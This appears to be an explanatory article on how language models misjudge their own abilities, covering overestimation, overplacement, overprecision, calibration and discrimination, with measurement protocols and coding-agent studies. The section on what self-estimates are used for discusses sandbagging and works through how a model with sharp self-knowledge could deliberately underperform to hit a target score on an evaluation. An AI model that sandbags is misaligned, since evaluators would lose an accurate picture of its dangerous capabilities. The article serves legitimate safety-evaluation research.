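# How AI systems misjudge their own abilities: absolute level, relative standing and precision, and what each error means for safety evaluation

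## Three ways to be wrong about one's own ability

A self-estimate is a system's stated or implied belief about how well it will do, or did, on a task. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce self-estimates whenever someone asks how likely they are to be right, and developers act on the answers. Moran and Whiting (2026) point out in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* that common techniques, such as choosing between models by their confidence or letting a model decline to answer, assume that stated confidence carries information about ability. Psychologists have studied the same kind of judgement in people for decades, mostly as "overconfidence". This term covers three separate errors, and a system can make any of them without the others.

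Suppose a language model is about to take a ten-question test. A tester can ask it how many questions it will get right, how its score will compare with other models' scores, and how sure it is of its forecast. The model forecasts 7 correct answers for itself and an average of 8 for the other models, and puts a 90% chance on its own score falling between 6 and 8. It then gets 5 right, while the other models average 4.

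The model forecast a score of 7 and got 5, so it overestimated its performance by 2 questions. **Overestimation** is a self-estimate above the system's actual performance, and **underestimation** is a self-estimate below it. The model made the opposite mistake about its standing relative to the others. It forecast that it would finish one question behind them but finished one ahead, an underplacement of 2 questions. **Overplacement** is an estimate of one's lead over others that is larger than the actual lead, and **underplacement** is an estimate that is smaller. A system that correctly predicts its winning margin has not overplaced itself, even if the forecast may look immodest.

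The range of 6 to 8 also missed the true score. This may be a sign of **overprecision**, which means giving a narrower range than one's errors justify. But even a well-judged 90% range should miss one time in ten, so testers need many forecasts to diagnose this error. **Underprecision** means giving a wider range than one's errors justify. A model that always gives a range of 0 to 10 will never miss, but that range is far too wide if its scores usually land within a point of its best guess.

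Placement also depends on the reference group, the other systems or people with which a system is compared. The same score of 5 can be ahead of one group and behind another. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) had models answer questions as an expert, a layman and a randomly chosen person, and compared the confidence expressed in those roles with the models' own. The "others" here are characters played by the model itself, which is a different reference group from rival models with real scores.

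### Where the division comes from

For *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy searched a large database of psychological literature for "overconfidence" and got 365 results, 72% of them empirical studies. Roughly 64% of the empirical studies examined overestimation, 5% overplacement and 31% overprecision. The 5% understates the amount of work on placement, since a separate search for "better-than-average" found another 146 articles. Researchers routinely assumed that all three errors had the same psychological causes, and often treated overestimation and overplacement as interchangeable.

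The findings were inconsistent. Hard tasks produced the most overestimation but also the most underplacement, and easy tasks did the reverse. To examine this, Moore and Healy gave 82 participants eighteen trivia quizzes of ten questions each, at three levels of difficulty. After each quiz, and before seeing the answers, participants estimated their own score and that of a randomly selected earlier participant. The table gives the averages in questions out of ten, with minus signs for underestimation and underplacement.

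| Quiz difficulty | Actual score | Estimated own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

On the hard quizzes, people answered fewer than one question in ten correctly but thought they had done about twice as well. They also rated themselves too low relative to others. Averaging the two errors into one score would have shown mild underconfidence and hidden both. The ranges that participants gave about a 90% probability contained the true score only 73% of the time, and they were too narrow at every level of difficulty. Moore and Healy argue that estimation and placement err in opposite directions because people have poor information about their own performance and even poorer information about everyone else's, but their theory explains little about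 why overprecision occurs.

Psychologists still disagree about how closely the three errors go together within one person. Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, gave 381 baseball fans three unrelated tasks. Overestimation on one task barely predicted overestimation on another (an average correlation of 0.12), and the same held for overplacement (0.10). Only overprecision was fairly consistent across tasks (0.68). Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), using the statistical methods of personality research, instead find a "core overconfidence" that all three forms share and that stays stable over long periods. The two positions can both be right, since a common tendency can exist and still be too weak to predict much about a single task. Even if a common core exists, it would not allow anyone to infer one error from another, because in Moore and Healy's experiment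 the same people switched from underplacement to overplacement when the quiz got easier.

This is much less settled for language models. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), which Don Moore co-wrote, measured the confidence of eleven models but left separating the three forms to future research.

### One answer or a whole test

Much of the confusion comes from how researchers measure confidence. The most popular method, which Moore and Healy found in roughly 74% of studies of overestimation, uses item confidence, the stated probability that one particular answer or task is right. In a typical item, respondents choose whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, then say how sure they are. Someone who picks "liqueur" with more certainty than their record on such questions supports has overestimated their chance of being correct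 and has also been too certain of what they know. The same stated probability reflects both errors, so item confidence cannot separate overestimation from overprecision.

The two errors cannot diverge on such an item, because a respondent who was far too sure of having picked the wrong option would be sure of the other option and would have picked it instead.

Michael and colleagues propose asking for an estimated score on a whole test, together with a degree of certainty about that score. This separates an error in the estimate from excessive certainty about it. A student who is convinced that she failed an exam she passed makes both errors, because she underestimates her score and is too certain of that estimate. Their own experiment, however, asked for confidence in single answers, and the models averaged 88% confidence with 79% of answers correct. The 9-point gap is real but mixes the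 two errors, as do most figures for the "overconfidence" of language models.

### Before the attempt or after it

A system can estimate its ability in advance, before it attempts a task, or after the fact, once it has produced an answer. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, observe that most research on models has dealt with after-the-fact confidence, although in-advance estimates matter more where failure is costly. If a coding agent begins a long job it cannot finish, inspecting the result afterward comes too late to save the time and money.

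A system's estimate of its own score can be less accurate after a task than before it, even though the system has more to go on. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared the two estimates in May and June 2024 using a version of the drawing game Pictionary, in which players had to name what 20 rough sketches depicted. Human players on average predicted 13.10 correct answers, estimated 12.87 afterwards, and got 12.38. Gemini 1.5 Flash predicted 10.03, raised its estimate to 14.40 after playing, and averaged 0.93 correct answers. ChatGPT-4, which played about as well as the humans, also gave a less accurate estimate afterwards. These are old models and one unusual task, but the result is enough to show that accuracy measured on one kind of estimate cannot be assumed to hold for the other.

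With newer models, it can be hard to separate a prediction made before an attempt from a judgment made after it. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they reply, so on a short problem they can work out the whole solution and only then report how likely they are to succeed. Moran and Whiting found models doing this on mathematics questions. Barkan and colleagues turned reasoning off in their experiments on short coding tasks to prevent it. The models therefore gave their estimates before attempting the tasks, but they were tested in a mode that many people would not use.

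### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed success rates. If a model gives each task in a large batch an 80% chance of success and passes 80% of them, those estimates are well calibrated. Discrimination is a model's ability to give higher estimates to tasks it will pass than to tasks it will fail, even if its estimates are too high or too low on average.

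A system can be calibrated without discriminating well between tasks it will pass and tasks it will fail, and the reverse is also possible. A model that estimates a 70% chance of success on each of 100 tasks, and passes 70 of them, is calibrated, but its estimates don't help predict which 30 it will fail. Another model might pass half its tasks, having given 95% to every task it passes and 90% to every task it fails. Its estimates sort the tasks perfectly but overstate its success rate by more than 40 percentage points. Researchers often measure discrimination by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen passed task got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failed one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect sorting.

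Both cases have rough counterparts in the data of Cash and colleagues. In March 2024 they had Gemini 1.0 Ultra predict the winners of nine Oscar categories fifteen times. On average, it expected to get 6.13 right and got exactly 6.13. This match slightly overstates its accuracy, because errors in single runs averaged 0.80 categories and happened to cancel out. Its AUROC was only 0.58, which the researchers could not distinguish from guessing. Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose forecasts at Pictionary were very inaccurate, reached 0.74. Cash and colleagues rightly advise scepticism about that second figure, because it rests on fewer than 30 correct answers in 600 attempts. Even so, Flash may well have been better at judging which of its answers were good, despite being far worse at judging its overall level.

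Terminology varies across the original papers. Cash and colleagues call calibration "absolute" accuracy and discrimination "relative" accuracy, where "relative" refers to comparing one answer with another, not to rank among other systems. Moran and Whiting use "calibration" to mean discrimination.

### What people want self-estimates for

Three problems in AI safety depend on self-estimates, and each draws on different parts of them.

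Deferral means declining a task or passing it to a person or another system. To decide when to decline, a model needs an accurate estimate of its own chance of success. If it can also pass the task on, it needs an accurate estimate of whether the recipient would do better, which is a question of placement.

Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability on an evaluation, for instance to appear less capable on a test of dangerous skills. Barkan and colleagues note that a system aiming for a low score has to predict which questions it can solve, and that it would score below its target if it overestimated its ability. Deliberate failure can also distort measurements of self-estimates. Moore and Healy paid participants for predicting their own scores, and realised that someone could predict zero and then get everything wrong on purpose. They checked 492 easy quizzes, found only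 11 scores of 0 or 1, and concluded that sandbagging had little effect on their results.

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, and its use of that knowledge. Barkan and colleagues cite earlier work on situational awareness that tested whether models know facts about themselves and their relation to other entities. A model that knows how its abilities compare with those of people, or of the model it replaced, has the same sort of knowledge.

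A single overconfidence figure leaves out most of the information these problems require. Suppose two models each pass 50 tasks out of 100 and each forecast 70, so both are overconfident by 20 points. Model A gives every task a 70% chance. Model B gives 95% to the tasks it will pass and 45% to the tasks it will fail. An operator could tell model B to decline every task it rates below 60%, and it would never fail a task it attempted. Under the same rule, model A would attempt all 100 tasks and fail half of them. If both models tried to sandbag to a score of 30, model B could attempt about 32 of its 95% tasks, spoil the rest and score 32. Model A, relying on its 70% forecasts, would attempt 43 tasks and score about 21. The 20-point figure also doesn't show whether either model would rank itself correctly against its predecessor, or how wide a margin of error it would put around its forecast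 of 70.

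## How to measure each error separately

The probability a model states for one answer fixes both its expected score and the uncertainty around that score. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, a model that is 70% sure of its answer expects a score of 0.7. The standard deviation of that forecast (roughly, how far outcomes typically land from the expected value) must be 0.46, because with only these two outcomes it always equals √(p × (1 − p)), where p is the stated probability. If the model raises its confidence to 90%, its expected score rises to 0.9 and the standard deviation falls to 0.30. If it is still right only 70% of the time, its expected score is too high and its standard deviation is too small.

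Adding up item confidences gives an expected score for the test, but it can't adequately replace the whole-test estimates that Michael and colleagues propose. Moore and Healy note that people tend to look more overconfident when they give a probability for each answer than when they estimate how many answers they got right, so the sum may differ from the same person's estimate of their total score. The sum also gives no spread unless the tester assumes that errors on different questions are independent, and they aren't when a model misunderstands a topic and gets many questions on it wrong.

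### A protocol for whole tests

Most of the design already exists in Moore and Healy's quiz experiment. Participants gave a probability for every possible score from 0 to 10, both for themselves and for another person. A version for language models could work as follows.

1. The tester chooses a set of tests that vary in difficulty and names the other systems in the reference group, for example the model's predecessor and two rivals. The tester also fixes the tools, reasoning budget and number of attempts that each system will get.
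2. Before each test, the model gives a probability for every score it might get. On a 100-item test it can give probabilities for bands of scores instead. The probabilities must add up to 100%.
3. The model does the same for each of the other systems, under the same test conditions.
4. The tester runs all the systems, using fresh conversations so that the model cannot see its own forecast and adjust its performance to match.
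5. The tester repeats the procedure over many tests.

Parts of the third step have precedents. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) prompts a model to forecast a named model's benchmark score from a description of the experiment and then pick one of ten confidence levels, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) includes a prompt that asks how likely a named model is to have answered a particular question correctly. Neither prompt asks for a full distribution of scores.

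Moore and Healy asked about one randomly selected person, rather than the average person, because an average varies much less than an individual score. Likewise, a model's average over repeated runs varies less than its score on a single run. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) measures a model's true accuracy on a question by sampling several answers, five in one example. Repetition reduces the effect of luck, but the forecast must refer to the same quantity that the tester measures. If a model forecasts a single run and the tester compares that forecast with an average of twenty runs, the model's range may look too wide even if it was right for a single run.

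Participants in the quiz experiment also had a reason to report their beliefs honestly. For each forecast they earned 1 + 2p − w dollars, where p was the probability they had given to the score that occurred and w was the sum of the squares of all eleven probabilities. Payments ranged from nothing for certainty about a wrong score to $2 for certainty about the right one. Under this rule, people maximise their expected earnings by reporting their actual beliefs. A tester can grade a model's forecasts with the same formula, but it is unclear whether describing such a payment to a model would make its forecasts more honest.

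The forecast should also come from a separate prompt. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* tested Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on expert-level physics questions in groups of ten. When the model had to answer the questions and estimate how many it had got right in the same prompt, its confidence and accuracy differed by 65 percentage points. The gap was about 17 points when it was asked only how many it could answer correctly, in a separate prompt. Its accuracy was around 25% both times, so almost all of the change in the gap came from its estimates.

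### Estimation and placement on one test

The tester first turns each distribution into an expected score, by multiplying every possible score by its stated probability and adding up the results. Two of the errors then follow by subtraction:

**Overestimation** = expected own score − actual own score

**Overplacement** = (expected own score − expected score of others) − (actual own score − actual score of others)

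Negative results mean underestimation and underplacement.

Suppose a model predicts that it will score 70 out of 100 on a test and that other systems will average 60. It scores 55 and they average 65. Its overestimation is 70 − 55 = 15 points. It predicted a 10-point lead and finished 10 points behind, so its overplacement is 10 − (−10) = 20 points.

Rearranging the second formula shows that overplacement equals the overestimation of oneself minus the overestimation of others. The model overestimated itself by 15 points and underestimated the others by 5, so its overplacement is 15 − (−5) = 20 points. Telling the model its rivals' results could remove only 5 of these points. If it had overestimated everyone by 15, it would have placed itself perfectly despite being wrong about every score.

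Luck affects both figures. A model with an independent 55% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly will typically score within about 5 percentage points of 55%, so chance is unlikely to explain a 15-point error. On a ten-question test, its score would typically vary by about 16 points, so chance could easily explain an error of that size.

The two measures are also partly linked by arithmetic, because both formulas include the model's expected and actual scores. Moore and Healy found a correlation of 0.29 between overestimation and overplacement within any given quiz, which they attributed to this overlap. Across the eighteen quizzes, the correlation was −0.64. A researcher who looked at only one quiz could have wrongly concluded that the two errors increase together.

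The sign of a published placement score should be checked, because papers don't all subtract in the same order. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* reverses Moore and Healy's order, so a positive "overplacement" score there means that the model overrated others by more than it overrated itself, which Moore and Healy would call underplacement.

### Why precision needs a run of tests

Suppose the model in the example also gave itself a 90% chance of scoring between 62 and 78, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5. It actually scored 55, well below that range. The range may have been too narrow, or it may have been the right width but centered on the wrong number. A single test cannot distinguish these, because it does not show how much of the error is systematic.

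More tests can separate the errors. The table shows two hypothetical models that made the same 15-point error on the first of eight tests and gave ranges of the same width on all eight. Each entry is the predicted score minus the actual score.

| Test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average error | Standard deviation of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | +15 | +9 | +21 | +12 | +18 | +22 | +8 | +15 | +15 | 5.2 |
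| Model D | +15 | −20 | +12 | +28 | −9 | −18 | +6 | −14 | 0 | 17.7 |

The 90% ranges of both models contained the true score on only one test in eight. Going by coverage alone, they are equally overprecise. But model C is consistently about 15 points too high, and once the tester subtracts this average error, the rest of its errors are about as large as its ranges implied. Model D has no tendency to overestimate or underestimate, and its ranges are far too narrow. The measure that tells them apart is a ratio:

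**Precision ratio** = standard deviation of the forecast errors around their own average ÷ standard deviation stated in the forecasts

A ratio above 1 indicates overprecision and a ratio below 1 indicates underprecision. Model C's ratio is about 1 and model D's is about 3.5. If the stated ranges differ in width from test to test, the tester can subtract the average error from each error, divide the result by the standard deviation stated for that test, and then measure the spread of the results. Scoring rules for ranges, which reward narrow ranges and penalise misses, still combine both kinds of mistake in one number.

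Eight tests are enough to show that model D's ranges are too narrow, but not to rule out the same problem in model C. If the errors are independent and roughly normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation of model D's errors runs from about 12 to 36, entirely above the stated 5. Model C's interval runs from about 3.4 to 10.5, so its ranges could still be half as wide as they should be. With 50 tests, the interval would narrow to run from about 16% below the measured value to 25% above it.

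Subtracting one average can leave other regular errors behind. Suppose a model overestimates its score by 25 points on hard tests and underestimates it by 5 on easy ones. With equal numbers of each, its average error is 10 points, and after subtracting that it is still 15 points off on every test. The ratio will then indicate overprecision, which is correct in one sense, because the model should have allowed for its poor sense of difficulty. But wider ranges would not fix the cause, so testers should also calculate the ratio separately for hard and easy tests.

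Moore and Healy's participants made this kind of mistake before they saw each quiz. They expected to score 5.36 on average and scored about 5.2, so there was almost no overall error to subtract. But the ranges they considered about 90% likely contained the true score only 55.1% of the time. They had not allowed for how much the quizzes varied in difficulty.

Weather forecasters face the same problem and often diagnose it with a chart that counts how often the actual outcome falls in each part of the forecast distribution, from bottom to top. As *Forecasting* (2020) explains, a flat chart indicates good calibration, a U shape indicates forecasts that are too narrow, and a dome indicates forecasts that are too wide. A consistent bias piles the outcomes up at one end. *GenCast* (2023), which presents an AI weather model, uses these charts to diagnose width, assuming that bias is relatively small.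 That assumption would not hold for Model C. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) argues that neither these charts nor comparisons of spread with error are sufficient, which is a reason to report the average error, the ratio and the chart together.

### Scores for item confidence

Most published results for language models are still based on item confidence. The three most common scores don't compare a system with other systems, so they can't detect a placement error.

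**AUROC**, the measure of discrimination from the previous section, depends only on the order of the estimates, with ties counting as half. A model could halve all its stated probabilities without changing its AUROC, so AUROC cannot detect overestimation.

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** groups answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin the tester takes the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers, ignoring its sign, and then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

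ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

ECE discards the sign of the gap between confidence and accuracy, so it does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Michael and colleagues therefore also report average confidence minus accuracy. ECE also ignores discrimination. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy gets a perfect score. The same constant would be miscalibrated on a harder set.

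The **Brier score** is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. Lower is better. A model minimises its expected Brier score by stating the true probabilities, which, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes, is not so for ECE. It also splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

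*Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) gives a procedure for splitting a score into miscalibration, uncertainty and discrimination. The tester first replaces the stated probabilities with the corrected probabilities that best fit the outcomes without reversing the original order. Miscalibration is the amount by which this correction improves the score. Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always states the overall pass rate. Discrimination is the amount by which the corrected probabilities improve on that forecaster's score. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) shows that this version of the split is exact and never produces negative components, unlike some earlier versions.

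The scores can disagree, as models A and B from the end of the previous section show. Both models pass half their tasks, but model A gives every task 70%, while model B gives 95% to the tasks it passes and 45% to those it fails.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence minus pass rate | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| ECE | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Miscalibration | 0.04 | 0.10 |
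| Discrimination | 0 | 0.25 |
| Uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 |

ECE ranks model B as the worse of the two, although model B's estimates are far more useful. The Brier score ranks them correctly here, but it can mislead when models face different tasks or have different pass rates. A model that passes 95% of its tasks and always states 95% gets a Brier score of about 0.05, which is better than model B's, even though its estimates don't distinguish its successes from its failures. For this reason, *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* compares the components only within a single dataset.

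This problem most affects comparisons between strong and weak models. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) found a correlation of −0.670 between accuracy and global calibration scores such as ECE across mainstream model families. Lower scores are better, so more accurate models looked better calibrated. Much of this advantage may reflect their larger share of correct answers, so claims that newer models judge their own abilities better need a control for accuracy.

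### Wording, hidden reasoning and sincerity

All of these formulas use the model's stated numbers, which depend on how the tester asks for them. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the usual 0–100 scale, each model's three most common confidence scores made up between 78% and 92% of all its scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100% confidence on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. When scores are this concentrated, most ECE bins are empty or nearly empty. For every model, scores on a 0–20 scale separated right from wrong answers somewhat better. Rounding can also distort stated ranges. For example, a range of 62 to 78 becomes a quarter wider if the model rounds it to 60 to 80.

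Rewording the question has a smaller effect, though not always a negligible one. In *Look It Up* (2025), two equivalent requests for confidence produced answers that correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet. The paper treats this as reassuring, which is largely right for discrimination but not for overestimation. If one wording raised every answer by ten points, measured overestimation would rise by ten points and the correlation would stay the same. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found stated confidence less stable when researchers reworded the request for confidence than when they reworded the request for an answer (0.913 against 0.986 on its robustness score).

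Estimates also depend on whose answer the model thinks it is judging. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models expressed more confidence in an answer they had given than in the identical answer from a user, whether or not the answer was correct. Confidence may also not be the best rating to ask for. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had twelve models rate their effort, ability and other qualities after each task. The most informative rating, usually effort or ability, had an AUROC about 7 to 10 percentage points higher than confidence on average. Some of that gain may come from picking the best of several ratings after seeing the results, but the result still suggests that a low AUROC for stated confidence can understate what a model can report.

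The probability that a model assigns to the words of its answer is just as sensitive to wording as the confidence it states, so testers can't avoid the problem by measuring that instead. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five small open models on four sets of questions, keeping each answer fixed and changing only the text before it. This shifted the difference in ECE between stated confidence and word probabilities by 0.287 on average, almost as much as the difference itself (0.304). In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, it reversed which measure looked better calibrated. A tester who uses only one wording therefore cannot know how much of a result is due to the model. Testers need to ask for the same forecasts in several wordings and report the results for each.

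Hidden reasoning is a particular problem for in-advance estimates, because a model can solve a short task before it gives its forecast. Barkan and colleagues either turned reasoning off or left it on and used software tasks that required many tool calls, which a model cannot complete by reasoning alone. For whole-test forecasts, a tester can also describe the test without showing the questions. The forecast then depends partly on how well the model guesses the questions' difficulty, so the tester should give every model the same description and a few sample questions.

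A model may also act on a different estimate from the one it states. One way to check is to vary the penalty for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points and declining earns nothing, a model that maximises its expected points should answer only when its estimated chance of being right is at least λ ÷ (1 + λ). At a penalty of 10 points, this threshold is 91%. The penalty at which the model stops answering therefore shows the estimate it is acting on.

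This works only if the model responds to the penalty. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, raised it as high as 100 points and found that models still answered almost everything. On the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, ten models' choices matched their stated confidence only 12% to 62% of the time. Barkan and colleagues, by contrast, found that choices did follow stated estimates when a success earned a dollar and a failure cost a dollar. Models may apply a consistent confidence threshold but not adjust it when the stakes change, which would fit both results. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) supports the first part of this explanation, because models in its experiments used an internal confidence signal to decide when to abstain. In some of the experiments,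 the researchers told the model what threshold to apply. This may be a more reliable way to learn which estimate a model acts on, since the model does not have to work out the threshold from the penalty.

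## Errors about absolute ability

Language models usually overestimate how well they will do. Some of the clearest evidence about estimates made in advance comes from coding, where automatic tests determine whether an attempt succeeded. In 2025, Barkan and colleagues ran two coding experiments, one with short problems that a model solves in a single reply and one with long repair jobs on existing software. Every model in both experiments overestimated its success rate. The error was not reliably smaller in more capable models, and it did not reliably shrink as a model worked through a task.

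### Forecasts for short coding tasks

BigCodeBench is a collection of 1,140 programming problems, each solved by writing one Python function. Barkan and colleagues showed a model each problem and asked how likely it was, from 0% to 100%, to solve it in a single attempt. They told the model not to solve the problem yet and warned that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake". Separately, they gave the model the same problem to solve and tested its code.

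The models, which came from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families, all predicted a higher success rate than they achieved. A companion post by the same researchers, *Do LLMs know what they’re capable of?* (2025), shows that GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, put its chance of success above 50% on every problem. This included the 193 problems, out of 1,140, that every model in the original line-up failed, GPT-4.1 among them.

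Most models' forecasts still separated their likely successes from their likely failures better than chance, with an AUROC above 0.5. These scores are hard to judge. The companion post suggests that easy and hard BigCodeBench problems may look much alike, in which case nobody could sort them well. Forecasts from human programmers on the same problems would help settle this, but the researchers had none.

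Barkan and colleagues ranked the models in each family by their average score on four general benchmarks. Among the Claude models, overestimation fell with each step up in ability and AUROC appeared to rise, though most still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models. The Llama and GPT families showed no trend in either measure.

Rising success rates alone could explain part of the Claude trend. If a family's models always predict a 90% success rate while their actual rate rises from 40% to 60%, their overestimation falls from 50 points to 30 without any gain in self-knowledge. Rising success rates explain the rise in AUROC less easily, but Cash and colleagues caution that success rate partly confounds AUROC too. The companion post, which covered five models per family, described ability and self-knowledge as apparently uncorrelated, with only a partial exception for Claude. The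 later paper added newer models, and its evidence for a trend is suggestive but still rests on a handful of models from one company.

### Estimates during long tasks

The second experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of tasks in which a model must fix a reported issue in an existing codebase. The model works as an agent, acting through a series of tool calls such as running a command or a test. Barkan and colleagues ran 499 of these tasks with a limit of 70 tool calls, which was almost always enough. After each call, they asked the model how likely it was to succeed at the task, and they asked once more after it submitted its work. They told the models that they were judging the accuracy of these estimates, not success at the tasks.

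Average overestimation increased for every Claude Sonnet model as it worked on a task, although the researchers had expected estimates to improve as a model got to know the task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. The researchers carried a finished task's last estimate forward to the remaining steps, so each average covers the same set of tasks and the pattern does not come from easy tasks dropping out early.

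The Sonnet models' discrimination, measured by AUROC, however, rose in the early steps and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve and slowly on tasks they would fail, so confidence on the failed tasks caught up later. The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

| Stage of the work | Average estimate, tasks it will solve | Average estimate, tasks it will fail | Gap |
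|---|---|---|---|
| First tool call | 75% | 70% | 5 points |
| Early steps | 90% | 73% | 17 points |
| Late steps | 93% | 91% | 2 points |

The agent's confidence estimates rise throughout, but those from the early steps are the most useful for spotting failures. An operator who waited for the agent to gather more evidence before asking for its confidence would get a worse warning.

AUROC rose as the work went on for every OpenAI model except GPT 5.1 with medium reasoning effort. However, discrimination was significantly better in the estimate after submission than in the one after the first tool call in only four of the ten set-ups: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT 5.1 with reasoning turned off. Several Sonnet models also recovered much of their lost discrimination when the researchers asked them to reflect on their submitted work.

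Barkan and colleagues found no advantage from reasoning. They had expected reasoning models to do better, since their training might encourage them to notice and correct mistakes. Four of the ten set-ups used reasoning (o1, GPT 5.1, Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5), and they were comparable to or worse than the others on both overestimation and discrimination. GPT 5.1 was tested with reasoning on and off, and its discrimination improved significantly only with reasoning off, though a single pair is limited evidence.

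The newest models in these experiments, GPT 5.1 and Sonnet 4.5, date from autumn 2025, but later research also found that agents overestimate themselves. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked agents to judge their work after finishing. The largest gap was for a Gemini agent that estimated its success rate at 77% when it was actually 22%. Agents also have difficulty with discrimination on long research tasks. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents searched for information over many steps and often abandoned one line of search for another. Early signs of uncertainty did not predict which tasks would fail, and stated confidence became much more predictive only after the last change of direction. This may be because early estimates refer to a plan that the agent later drops. The finding has limited practical value because nobody watching the agent work can know which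 change will be the last.

In one agent study, Sonnet's confidence estimates on coding tasks were most informative early on, while in the other, the research agents' estimates were most informative late. The tasks may explain the difference, since a coding agent can see the relevant code within a few steps, but a research agent may not know for a long time whether the answer exists. A single AUROC for "agents" would not show when the estimates can be trusted.

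### People and models before and after a test

The Pictionary study described earlier suggested that people learn from taking a test and models do not. Two later experiments by Cash and colleagues complicate that finding. In each, 110 people took a quiz once and four chatbots took it 100 times each. The first quiz, from January and February 2025, had 22 questions about obscure numerical facts, such as how many baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season. Participants only had to say whether the true number was above or below a given value, so guessing would earn 11 points on average. The second quiz, from March 2025, had 30 questions about an unnamed university, based on data that was not online, and guessing would earn 15 points on average.

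The errors in the table are the estimated score minus the actual score.

| Quiz | Player | Actual score | Error before | Error after | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts (22) | People | 11.52 | −0.37 | −1.83 | 0.50 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 13.81 | +3.33 | +3.40 | 0.57 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.82 | +4.94 | +6.65 | 0.62 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.16 | −2.05 | −1.10 | 0.65 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.16 | +1.60 | +0.53 | 0.48 |
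| University (30) | People | 15.45 | +2.51 | +1.27 | 0.52 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 16.30 | +6.39 | +6.62 | 0.54 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.68 | +1.07 | +3.56 | 0.58 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.28 | −0.34 | +0.98 | 0.52 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.10 | +3.94 | +3.38 | 0.54 |

*AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel's Carnegie Mellon University article about the research, reports that only people appeared able to adjust their expectations afterwards. That fits Gemini, which became more overconfident after both quizzes, but not Claude. On the first quiz, both Claude models estimated their scores more accurately after taking it than before, while people did not improve. People's average estimate was nearly correct before the quiz but 9.69 after it, which is lower than the score they could have expected from tossing a coin.

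Cash and colleagues suggest that people judge their performance partly by how the task felt, such as how easily an answer came to mind, and that models have no such experience. This could explain why the models did so badly at Pictionary. It is less convincing as a general account because Claude Haiku 3.5 improved after both quizzes and, if the researchers are right, did so without any such experience.

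Claude Sonnet 3.5 clearly underestimated itself on the first quiz. It expected about two fewer correct answers than it got, and afterwards still put its score about one too low. Sonnet 3.7 slightly underestimated itself before the second quiz and overestimated itself after it. Some other results show hardly any average error. ChatGPT-3.5, predicting the results of American football games in late 2023, estimated that 67.1% of its picks would be right, and 66.4% were, though this covers only nine weeks of games. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, which studies how models act on their confidence, describes tendencies towards both overconfidence and underconfidence and attributes them partly to the decision thresholds of individual models. Models usually overestimate themselves, but not always, and the same model can err in different directions on different tasks. Sonnet 3.5, for example,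 overestimated itself on BigCodeBench.

A model can estimate its total score well and still have a low AUROC, which measures how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. After the first quiz, Haiku's estimated score was off by only half a question, but its AUROC was no better than chance. Gemini 1.5 Flash had the largest average error on that quiz but the second-highest AUROC. Low AUROCs on the second quiz are harder to interpret because most players scored close to the 15 points they could get by guessing, and when right answers are mostly lucky, confidence can do little to separate them from wrong ones.

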